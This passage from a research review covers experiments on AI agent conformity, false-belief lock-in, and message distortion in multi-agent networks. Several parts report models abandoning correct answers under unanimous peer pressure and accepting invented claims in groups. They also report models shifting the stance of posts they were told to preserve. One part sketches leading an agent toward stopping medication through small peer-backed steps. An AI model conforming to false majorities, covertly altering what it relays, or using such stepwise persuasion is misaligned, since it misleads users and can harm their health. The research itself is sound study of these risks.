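Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the others support an option, an agent with *β* = 1 chooses it about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. With *β* = 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. When *β* is above 1, a small accidental lead grows into a large one.

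In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation, while agents running on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, *β* fell as groups grew. Full agreement became very unlikely above roughly 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo agents could reach it in groups of up to about 1,000.

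A larger group thus weakened the pull of a majority in De Marzo and colleagues' tests, while Baumann and Starnini's agents needed support from a smaller share of their contacts when they had more contacts. The prompts may explain the difference. In Baumann and Starnini's setup, an agent told that 20 of 100 contacts support a post has no information about the other 80, who may not have seen it. In De Marzo and colleagues' lists, everyone who doesn't support one option supports the other.

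In one of their checks, they named the two options "yes" and "no", and the models strongly preferred "yes" whatever the group did. The same preference could affect other tests. Baumann and Starnini's agents had to answer YES or NO, so part of their willingness to share may come from the wording. Repeating that test with "no" meaning sharing would help to show how much.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and their task had no right answer. In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls the set-up deliberately minimal and expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. Whether they would also make it easier to agree on a falsehood probably depends on what the agents are rewarded for.

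### Consensus that outlives its support

A group of agents can keep a belief after the pressure that created it has gone. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this by making some of their 30 agents permanent believers in the forecast. They raised the share of these agents from zero to 40% in stages and then lowered it back to zero. The other agents could accept or abandon the forecast at each step.

At first, an ordinary agent sees few believers and rarely accepts the forecast. As the number of permanent believers grows, enough agents pass their thresholds to set off a cascade, and every agent in the network soon believes the forecast.

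Once the ordinary agents have accepted the forecast, the researchers lower the number of permanent believers. Each ordinary agent still sees that all its contacts believe. It is also now told that it currently believes the forecast and asked whether it will maintain or abandon that belief, rather than whether it accepts the forecast. Almost every agent maintains the belief, so its contacts see no change and maintain it too. An agent that does abandon the belief becomes undecided in a network full of believers and may well accept it again. The group still believed the forecast when no permanent believers remained.

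Less plausible forecasts needed more pressure to establish, but once all the agents believed them, they were just as stable as plausible ones. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was therefore largest for the least plausible forecast.

The change of question caused part of this. Telling a model that it already believes something encourages it to stay consistent, and the prompt gave no reason for the belief that the model could re-examine. No agent in the network argued against the forecast either. The next day's weather would also have shown the 45°C forecast to be wrong, but the simulation never reached the next day.

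Persistence doesn't require agents to know what they believed before, however. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found it in agents that had no memory and saw only the others' current opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and extended the formula for majority-following with a term *h* for the model's own preference:

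½[1 + tanh(*β*(*d* + *h*))].

The outcome depends on whether the preference is strong enough to overcome a unanimous majority. Suppose *β* is 2, all agents have chosen the wrong one of two options, and every agent chooses again in each round. When agents see an even split, they pick the right option 69% of the time in one group (*h* = 0.2) and 88% of the time in another (*h* = 0.5). The table shows the share of each group that then supports the right option.

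| Round | Agents right 69% of the time at an even split | Agents right 88% of the time at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 26% |
| 3 | 6% | 52% |
| 4 | 6% | 90% |
| 5 | 6% | 99% |

In the group with the stronger preference, enough agents break away in the first round to make it easier for others in the next. In the other group, too few break away to sway the rest, and the error persists. With *β* at 2, a group recovers only if its agents are right more than about 74% of the time when opinion is divided. This threshold is higher for models that follow the majority more strongly. A group can therefore stay wrong even if its agents are right most of the time when opinion is divided.

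De Marzo and colleagues used the model Gemma 3 27B to test whether stubborn agents could change the opinion of a group of 50 ordinary agents. In one test, they added 35 stubborn agents that supported classifying people by biological sex, an opinion the group normally rejected in favour of gender self-identification. The group switched and kept its new position after the stubborn agents left. In a test on energy sources, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's position only while they were present.

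For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma agents could get stuck on the position Gemma would normally reject. The share was about 60% for the tested version of Google's Gemini and 30% for the tested version of ChatGPT. Most of the pairs concern values or tastes, such as cats versus dogs, so the results show that a group can get stuck but not how often this would happen with a factual error. Every agent also saw all the others' opinions. In a network with fewer connections, small groups of dissenters might survive more easily.

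A false belief that has locked in this way is hard to remove by correcting one agent at a time, because the corrected agent returns to contacts who all disagree with it. Correcting many agents at once, or hiding the others' opinions while each agent reconsiders, should work better in these models.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Following a majority is a sensible way to choose between "k" and "z", but it is more worrying when an agent gives up an answer it knows is right. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested this in people by asking them which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), people went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when a single ally gave the right answer.

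*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted the experiment for models that can read images. The models compared lines, colours or numbers of dots, and the prompt listed up to ten earlier answers from other participants. Models that answered correctly on their own made more mistakes as the prompt listed more wrong answers, and some eventually agreed with the group almost every time. In a few large models, the error rate levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as it does in people.

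Dissent made the models less likely to conform, as it had with Asch's participants. In detailed tests of Qwen2.5 32B, conformity fell markedly when 20% of the listed answers were correct, and it almost disappeared when half were. This makes omissions from AI summaries more serious. If the summary that Chloe's agent reads leaves out Ben's doubts about beetroot juice, the agent loses the only dissent that might have kept it from following the rest.

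Conformity rose steadily as the task became harder. Confidence in the right answer did not consistently make a model less likely to conform. Larger models resisted better on simple tasks but still conformed on tasks at the limit of their ability. Models also agreed more readily with scientists and judges than with children or chatbots, so an agent might discount a claim from another AI but accept the same claim once a person has forwarded it.

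By contrast, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a version of Asch's test in which two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B ignored a unanimous wrong majority almost every time. When the prompt named the experiment, the Llama models still ignored the majority, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform, probably because it was reproducing Asch's results from its training data. Any test that resembles a famous experiment carries this risk, including the line task of Bellina and colleagues, although their colour and dot tasks gave nearly the same results. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't establish how often agents in general abandon a correct answer.

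### Tests on recent frontier models

Most of these agents ran on models that were small or a few generations old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash from Google. The models filled the gap in ten English sentences instead of comparing lines. One sentence described a rainforest's destruction going ahead despite protests, and GPT-6 Luna most often filled the gap with "relentless".

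Each model first completed every sentence 100 times without being given options, to show which words it used regularly and which it never used. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone, then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked its less preferred word. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured how many percentage points the group's word gained. The table gives the average gains with ten other participants when the alternative was the model's most frequent word.

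| Word chosen by the group | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A word the model also used regularly | 49 |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| An unused word with a partly different meaning | 24 |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 |

A single other participant produced a gain of 22 points when the model already used the word. The effect grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed little. All six models conformed. With ten participants, the gain for a regularly used word ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

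Size and recency alone therefore don't make a model immune to its peers. But these models changed their answer only when the group's answer was close to their own, and ten unanimous participants couldn't get them to choose a word that changed the meaning of the sentence. Banerjee and Moghaddas's small models, which were prompted to weigh their peers' views, accepted even implausible forecasts under enough pressure. A frontier model may be much better at resisting a blatant falsehood, but the word-choice test included no false claims, and choosing a suitable word is a matter of taste.

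Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but didn't test, that someone could still lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each supported by a few other agents. In the beetroot example, Ana's agent might refuse to accept that juice can replace blood-pressure tablets. Its contacts could first claim that the juice lowers blood pressure a little, then that some people who drink it need a smaller dose of the tablets, and only later suggest stopping them. If the agent treats each accepted claim as its own view, the last step may no longer seem far from what it believes.

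## Tests of how messages change when AI relays them

The agents in these tests received a claim in fixed wording and only had to accept or reject it. An agent that passes a claim on usually rewrites it first, and the next agent sees only the new version. Small changes can then add up, as in the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

### The arithmetic of repeated relaying

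Suppose each relay reverses a yes-or-no claim with probability *e*, whatever the other relays do. Two reversals cancel out, so the claim arrives correctly if the number of reversals is even. After *L* relays, the chance of this is

½[1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*L*].

With *e* at 5%, the claim is right 95% of the time after one relay, 80% after five and 67% after ten. With more relays, the figure falls toward 50%. This decline is one argument for limiting how many times people can forward a message.

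Random reversals would at least be unbiased, since they correct false claims as often as they corrupt true ones. Comparing separate chains could also help catch errors. If three chains each carry the claim through ten relays, the majority version is right 75% of the time.

Language models don't make random reversals, because their changes lean in a common direction. Suppose a model drops the doubt from a doubtful message with probability *a* and adds doubt to a confident one with probability *b*. A message that started with a doubt still has one after *L* relays with probability

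*b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)](1 − *a* − *b*)^*L*.

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 1%, this is 14% after ten relays and about 5% in the long run. The long-run figure is the same for a message that started without any doubt, so it doesn't depend on what the first person wrote. Extra chains don't help much, because they all tend to lose the same thing. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) calls such end points attractors. Its experiments tracked properties such as text length and positivity, and showed that biases too small to notice in one output can build up over a chain.

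### A hundred relays in a row

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 relays. Each relay was a fresh session of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash that received only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. After the last relay, the model rewrote the message once more for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each text, in five studies of different kinds of content.

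The first study used a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. An average of 8.8 of its 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, and the article shrank to about 50 words.

| Detail | Share surviving 100 relays |
|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% |
| Mention of the city council | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| Result of the council's vote | 30% |
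| Percentages, quotes, claims and hedges | Under 25% for each type |

After a single relay, half of the hedges and half of the claims attributed to particular people were gone. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative statements therefore reach the end of a chain as firm ones. But the article had only two hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and both were part of objections to the project, so the objections may have been dropped altogether rather than made firmer.

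The second study tested certainty more directly, with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners. On a scale from 0 (very tentative) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so relaying made tentative versions firmer and assertive ones less so. The same effect would weaken a boastful claim about beetroot juice, which could reduce error, but it would also weaken a pharmacist's justified warning against stopping the tablets.

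Disagreement also became less visible. The original text in the third study described three views on data privacy and explained that each involved trade-offs. On average, the final texts kept fewer than one of the three views, and only 59% still mentioned a trade-off. General frameworks replaced phrases such as "one perspective" and no longer showed who held which view.

In the fourth study, each text contained four arguments about a political question. The more persuasive arguments kept 25% of their key terms and the less persuasive ones 14%, while arguments for and against were preserved about equally well. When each argument was relayed alone, the more persuasive ones had little or no advantage. A correct but unexciting objection may therefore be most at risk of being lost when an assistant summarises a lively group chat.

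The fifth study followed emotions in posts about a job change. A language model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious after 100 relays, but only 27% after the final rewrite for a human reader. Most of the rest sounded hopeful. A worried message about someone's blood pressure could therefore reach Chloe sounding encouraging, even if every earlier relay had kept the worry.

For each study, Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people to read either the original texts or versions that had passed through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Readers of the relayed version also found it less informative. But readers of the sweetener texts found the relayed versions more credible. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

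| Rating | Tentative text, original | Tentative text, relayed | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Relaying made people more willing to share the text but no more willing to act on it. Part of the gain in credibility may come from style, because one original was written to sound tentative and the other to sound boastful, and readers may prefer ordinary prose.

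The hedges and quotes disappeared within the first few relays, so it matters less that few real messages pass through 100 AI systems. A more serious limitation is that all the chains used one model and one instruction. An instruction to share the important parts encourages the model to leave things out.

### When the source disappears

When a message loses a doubt or a source, the harm is particularly great in a trust network because people there combine messages from several contacts. Suppose Chloe gives the beetroot claim a 10% chance of being true, and each independent report triples the odds. One report raises her estimate to 25%, and three raise it to 75%. If all three trace back to the man at Ben's gym, they count as only one, and her estimate should be 25%.

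Chloe can work this out if the messages mention the man. If the relays leave him out, she sees three friends who seem to agree, and the claim passes a two-source threshold even though it has only one source.

Rewriting also makes it harder to tell whether messages share an origin. Three messages from the same source look independent once they are worded differently, whereas identical wording would have made the connection obvious. If assistants give every message a similar tone and structure, independent reports may also start to look like copies.

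Corrections can also lose their source when an AI relays them. Agents that trust experts more than rumour-spreaders, as Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents did, can tell them apart only if the message says who made the claim. "Ana's pharmacist says juice can't replace the tablets" may be enough to convince Farid, but if the message leaves out the pharmacist, he has no more reason to believe it than any other opinion in the chat.

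### The effect of instructions

A capable model can pass on nearly all of a message if instructed to. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short work briefs containing twelve invented facts and instructed them to reissue the complete brief at every relay. After six relays, DeepSeek-v4-flash still had at least 97% of the facts in each of five formats, from free prose to structured data. When the instruction also asked it to keep names and numbers word for word, it lost none. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

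Zeng's briefs and Ghafouri and Ferrara's article differ in too many ways to show how much of this fidelity comes from the instruction to be accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) isolates the instruction's effect in a rerun of an earlier telephone game with 15 AI agents, in which messages had stayed accurate. Without the instruction, messages drifted from the original significantly faster. The translation chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also suggest that instructions affect accuracy. Longer chains distorted texts more, while restrictive prompts and a lower temperature (a setting that makes a model's output less random) reduced the distortion without eliminating it.

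A relay that preserves a message accurately also preserves its errors. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name was still there three relays later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived about equally often in chains without the swap. The error did not noticeably damage the other facts. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so the relays had no way to detect it. A model might recognise the beetroot claim as false from its training, but if it is told to pass on everything unchanged, it will still relay the claim.

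### Small shifts in opinion

Language models told to preserve a message's meaning can still change its stance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts or draft new ones from people's arguments. The posts covered 13 contested topics, and the models were told to keep the voice and meaning of the original. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a similar tool for improving posts. Automatic classifiers scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

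All nine models shifted the stance of posts, mostly in similar directions. According to the institute's summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models tended to shift posts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). For example, the models expressed positive views of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable.

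Ghafouri and Ferrara found almost no advantage for either political side, but they measured which arguments the model kept, while Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how strongly each text took a side. The two measures can differ because a model can keep every argument and still make one side sound more enthusiastic.

To see what such shifts could do in a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people hold on to part of their initial opinion. In the simplest version, an AI system edits everything that people read from each other:

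*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λx*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ[*mx*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *m*)*ν*].

Here *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s opinion, *λ* is stubbornness and *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of *j* on *i*. The AI leaves an opinion of *ν* unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards *ν*, more strongly when *m* is small. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. It has the same effect as a stubborn agent linked to everyone, although no such agent is among anyone's contacts.

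If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly distributed, the group's average opinion finally moves by

(1 − *λ*)/[*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)]

times the shift from editing everyone's initial opinion once. Suppose the average starts at 0.40, *ν* is 0.80 and *m* is 0.9. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.04, and without AI the average would stay at 0.40.

| Stubbornness *λ* | Final shift as a multiple of the first | Final average |
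|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The shift grows because people adopt part of the edited opinion and express it in their next post, which the AI then edits again. With *λ* at 0.2, a group that leaned against a proposal ends up slightly in favour. The average cannot move past 0.80, however long the group talks.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with shifts estimated from one model's edits. With 60% of users editing their posts through the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, the largest value across a range of settings. The simulation assumed that these users edited every post and that users took edited posts at face value, so it shows what small shifts could do but doesn't measure their effect on real users.

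Most of these topics have no correct answer, so a shift in opinion is not necessarily an error. For a factual claim, the same mechanism would pull the whole group towards the AI's position, whether or not that position is closer to the truth.

A platform can also influence the direction in which messages change through its instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the model Grok adds context, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed one guideline to challenge mainstream narratives.

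### Rewriting in character

A personal agent may write in its owner's style or take on the owner's outlook. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 21 personas, including a young parent, a religious leader, a medical expert and a neutral news agency, and rewrite each of ten short news articles 30 times in a row.

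After each rewrite, an AI auditor checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to ten factual questions. The misinformation index is the number of correct answers the auditor could no longer find. Maurya and colleagues averaged the index over each chain. They called an average of up to 1 a "factual error", an average above 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda".

When one persona did all the rewriting, 66 of 210 chains reached the top category. The young parent persona had the highest average, 5.5, while medical experts, investigative journalists and the neutral news agency stayed below 2. When the chains mixed personas at random, 179 of 210 reached the top category.

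Mixed chains probably did worse because a lost fact is hard to recover. A chain tends to end with only the facts that every rewriter kept, and a mixed chain is likely to include several personas that drop many facts. A message that passes through many people's agents faces the same problem, since one careful agent can't restore what an earlier one removed. The results also depended on the article, and one of the education articles stayed in the lowest category in 20 of 21 same-persona chains.

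The category names are stronger than the index justifies, because it counts an omitted fact the same as a false one. A fair summary that leaves out four of the ten facts would count as propaganda. Some of the distortion also came from the model following instructions, since many of the prompts specified what to emphasise. The left-wing persona, for instance, was told to highlight inequality and corporate exploitation.

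The auditor is another weak point. Maurya and colleagues assume that it makes no mistakes, but in some mixed chains the index rose to 5 and then fell back to 1 or 0. Each rewriter saw only the previous version, so either a later rewriter guessed the missing facts correctly or the auditor graded inconsistently. An AI grader may also overlook changes that an AI rewriter treats as harmless. Zeng also used an AI grader, but checked it with a simple program that searched each message for the exact wording of the facts.

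### Compared with people

People also change stories when they retell them, often more than AI does. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people and an early version of ChatGPT were given the same 116 stories and the same instructions, in chains of three retellings. ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in the first retelling and then changed little. People kept shortening the stories, and 55% to 60% of the words and concepts in each of their retellings were new.

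In one story, a lonely man's neighbours say they have work to do to avoid discussing politics with him. By the third human retelling, the man and his wife fought over politics, which nobody in the original did. ChatGPT kept the basic situation but presented the work as the neighbours' real reason, losing the hint that it was an excuse. The comparison favours ChatGPT in one respect, because people had to retell the story from memory while ChatGPT had access to the text.

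People also tend to change messages in the same direction. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), messages about risks gradually lost their content as people passed them on, but the sense of danger grew. Gemini's final rewrites, which turned anxiety into hope, had roughly the opposite effect. An AI relay might therefore calm a false alarm that people would have exaggerated, but it might equally make a real danger seem less urgent. However, Breithaupt and colleagues cite a study in which an early version of ChatGPT, like people, favoured negative and threatening content when it retold stories.

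All of these experiments used single chains, so no one could compare different versions of a message. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which information survived better when people learned once from each of two people than when they learned twice from the same person. In a trust network, Chloe could notice that Ana's version of a message includes a doubt that Dev's does not, unless the same assistant has summarised both.

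A capable AI relay is likely to be more faithful than a person retelling a message from memory, at least if it is told to pass on everything, including doubts and sources. But people in group chats often forward messages, which copies them exactly. An assistant may report what Grace said over lunch more accurately than Hugo remembers it, but its summary of Ben's written message may be less accurate than a forwarded copy.

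## Simulated populations of AI agents on different networks

In a trust network, unlike in a chain, each agent hears from several contacts, who may also talk to each other. Researchers can simulate this by connecting many AI agents in a network, letting them interact for some rounds, and repeating the run with different links, which nobody could do with the friendships of 10,000 people. The results show directly how AI agents affect each other. Some researchers also use these simulations to predict what people would do, but those predictions depend on the agents behaving like people.

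### Overturning a convention

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing the naming game. Two linked agents meet, and each picks one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group, but the population usually settles on one word.

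The simulations used probabilities recorded beforehand because querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive. For *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) described every possible memory to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and recorded how likely each model was to pick each word. With two words and five encounters there are at most 1,365 possible memories, so a list of probabilities can replace the model. Simulations using these lists closely matched simulations that queried the models directly.

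A group of agents can settle on a different word from the one its members prefer individually. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The network can also change which word a group settles on. In populations of 10,000, GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he" when everyone could meet everyone, but 95% of runs ended with "he" when each agent had four fixed contacts. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

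Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a population gives up a word it has agreed on. They replaced some of 10,000 agents with committed agents that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. They did this on a very uneven network, where some hubs had up to 100 contacts, and on a nearly even one, where most agents had four or five. The table gives the median of that share across all models, word pairs and directions. It also gives the committed agents' share of link ends, which follows from how contacts are distributed in each network. An agent with 50 contacts holds 50 link ends.

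| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network: share of agents | Share of link ends | Nearly even network: share of agents | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most contacts | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Fewest contacts | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

The share of agents needed to overturn the convention depends greatly on their position in the network, but they need nearly the same share of link ends wherever they are. In this game, the committed agents' share of link ends is roughly the chance that an ordinary agent's next encounter is with one of them. On the very uneven network, they typically overturn the convention when that chance reaches about one in six, which takes about 260 agents at the hubs or about 3,500 at the nodes with the fewest contacts. The agents don't trust hubs more than anyone else, and the match in link ends suggests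 that hubs matter here mainly because they take part in more encounters, although the match is looser for averages than for these medians.

Most earlier studies used fully connected groups, which can make agents look harder to sway than they are. When every agent could meet every other, Phi-4 populations gave up their preferred word once 29% of agents, placed at random, were committed to a different one. With only four contacts per agent, 13% was enough. For Llama populations, the threshold instead rose from 24% to 31%, so the effect depends on the model.

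Neither "she" nor "he" is the right answer in this game, because a convention is neither true nor false, so an agent plays well by following its contacts. But an agent that knows beetroot juice can't replace blood-pressure tablets has a reason to resist contacts who say it can. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how many committed agents it takes to spread a falsehood. The advantage of frequent contact probably does apply to beliefs, whether true or false.

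### Agents that choose their own contacts

In Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, AI agents helped form their own network while answering questions or debating, whereas Passaro and colleagues fixed the links in advance. The network started with four agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, some agents wrote a paragraph to persuade others to connect to them. The recipients decided how much text, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to give each connection.

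When some agents ran on a stronger model and others on a weaker one from the same company, the stronger agents generally became more central. But the role in an agent's prompt could matter more than its ability. Agents that explained answers became more central than agents that verified them when all ran on the same Gemini model, and they usually kept this advantage when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. If personal agents behave similarly, one that explains the benefits of beetroot juice at length could gain more influence than one that checks whether those benefits are real.

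The procedure contributed to this concentration. Once a type of agent had received many connections, the procedure offered agents of that type to others more often, so an early lead tended to grow whatever the agents thought of each other. The agents' own decisions determined which type gained the lead.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and ran 50 questions through them for five rounds each. Hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) spread faster and reached more agents when they came from a central agent, while those from agents at the edge often stayed there. True evidence also spread better from the centre. According to the paper's text, this comparison is between central and peripheral sources, but according to the chart's caption, it is between networks with reliable and unreliable agents at the centre, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes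 from position alone.

A further test weakened the connections from explainers to verifiers. This slightly improved the truthfulness of the answers when the explainers were less reliable, but reduced it when the central agents were reliable. Limiting the influence of hubs is therefore not a safe rule unless someone knows whether the hubs are usually right.

### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used the shapes of five real personal networks from Twitter, each with 18 to 42 accounts. AI agents took the place of the users and posted, commented, liked and reposted for ten rounds. One agent, at the node with the most followers, had instructions to argue for one of 55 policy statements. In half of the 4,400 runs, another agent argued against it. After each round, the researchers asked all other agents for their view and calculated a score from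 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved at least 0.1 towards its position in the four sparser networks, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. But with two persuaders, more agents moved towards the statement in the densest network (49% to 68%) than in the sparser ones (37% to 55%).

A single persuader had a weaker effect in the dense network, possibly because each agent saw at most ten threads per round, so the persuader's posts had more competition. But the results are too limited to show that density protects a group from a lone persuader. There was only one dense network, and the researchers based each agent's initial view on its closeness to the persuaders, so the networks differed in starting opinions as well as in who talked to whom.

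The opponent also changed where opinions ended up. With one persuader, average views moved towards the persuader and away from the model's default, which is the answer it gave without any discussion. With two opposing persuaders, average views ended close to that default. If this also holds for factual questions, a correction might work without persuading the agent, by offsetting the false claim enough for the agent to return to its model's default answer. That would help with beetroot juice, but not with a claim the model gets wrong by default, because all agents that run on that model would return to the same error.

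Agents without instructions to persuade also passed on some influence. In the runs with two persuaders, seeing about 50 posts directly from the opponent was associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 towards its side. The opponent's posts that arrived through other agents were associated with a shift of 0.015 to 0.053. These associations may not be causal, since the researchers didn't assign posts to readers at random. In the runs with one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw hardly predicted how far it moved.

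The agents rarely said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages reversed a position and 12% softened one, although the scores moved much more. Someone who reads only the messages in a network of agents could therefore miss a spreading belief until the agents act on it.

### Specialists and assigned roles

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) used 20 statements about medicines. Unlike policy statements and conventions, which have no agreed right answer, these were either true ("Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma") or false ("Ethinylestradiol is indicated for the treatment of dry cough"). Its simulation, CoevolveSim, placed 48 agents on random or clustered networks. Each agent first judged a statement alone. In each of the next ten rounds, it learned how many of its contacts agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and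 which roles they had, such as physician or mathematician.

Savcisens and colleagues compared four kinds of population in 2,560 runs. When all agents ran on the same Llama model and had the same role, they started with identical answers and barely changed them. Giving them random roles made them change their views about twice as much, but mostly back and forth. Agreement in the group didn't change significantly, although most of these runs began with everyone in agreement, so it couldn't have increased.

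Using different models had a much larger effect. When the researchers added versions of Llama with further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity, about 70% of agents gave the most common answer at the start, and this share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over the ten rounds. Some agents now consistently influenced their contacts more than others did, but these differences explained at most 6% of the variation in influence. Matching each specialist's role to its training had no detectable effect on agreement.

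The network's structure mattered less than the mix of AI models. Agreement rose on both random and clustered networks, slightly more on random ones. A simple statistical model could reproduce the group's level of agreement from each agent's current answer and the overall distribution of answers. Replacing the overall distribution with the answers of each agent's contacts gave slightly worse results. In a network of only 48 agents, an agent's contacts probably resemble the whole population too closely for the difference to matter much.

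The study measured agreement, not accuracy. If 34 of 48 agents accept a statement at the start and 42 accept it at the end, agreement has grown, but the group has become more accurate only if the statement is true. Savcisens and colleagues report only the combined result for true and false statements, which doesn't show whether specialists amplify or dampen false beliefs. Someone could find out by analyzing the true and false statements separately in the published simulation data.

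### Collective false memories

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tested whether AI agents can develop a shared error similar to the Mandela effect, in which many people misremember the same event. It used 540 invented claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. In each, a made-up thing was assigned to some category, for example a certain product to those a company had released.

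In the main test, one agent promoted a claim for ten rounds to five agents that were "honest" only in the sense that they had no instruction to support it. Each agent read its contacts' messages, searched a simulated web, kept private notes and decided whether to accept the claim. The promoter and any honest agent that accepted the claim also published articles supporting it, which the others could find in later searches. An agent could therefore find articles that repeated its own group's mistake but looked like evidence.

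| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 95% |

Testing an agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave in a group with access to shared sources. Qwen3-32B rejected or doubted every claim when asked directly, but after ten rounds it was the most susceptible of the ten models. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

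Accepting these claims was sometimes reasonable. The background pages never mentioned the invented things, so the only pages about them supported the claim. A careful person who had never heard of a new product might also believe it exists after reading three articles about it. Accepting the impossible claims was not reasonable, but four Qwen models still did so 82% of the time on average, compared with 98% for highly plausible claims. Models would be less likely to accept a false claim about blood-pressure tablets, because the web and their training data contain plenty of information against it.

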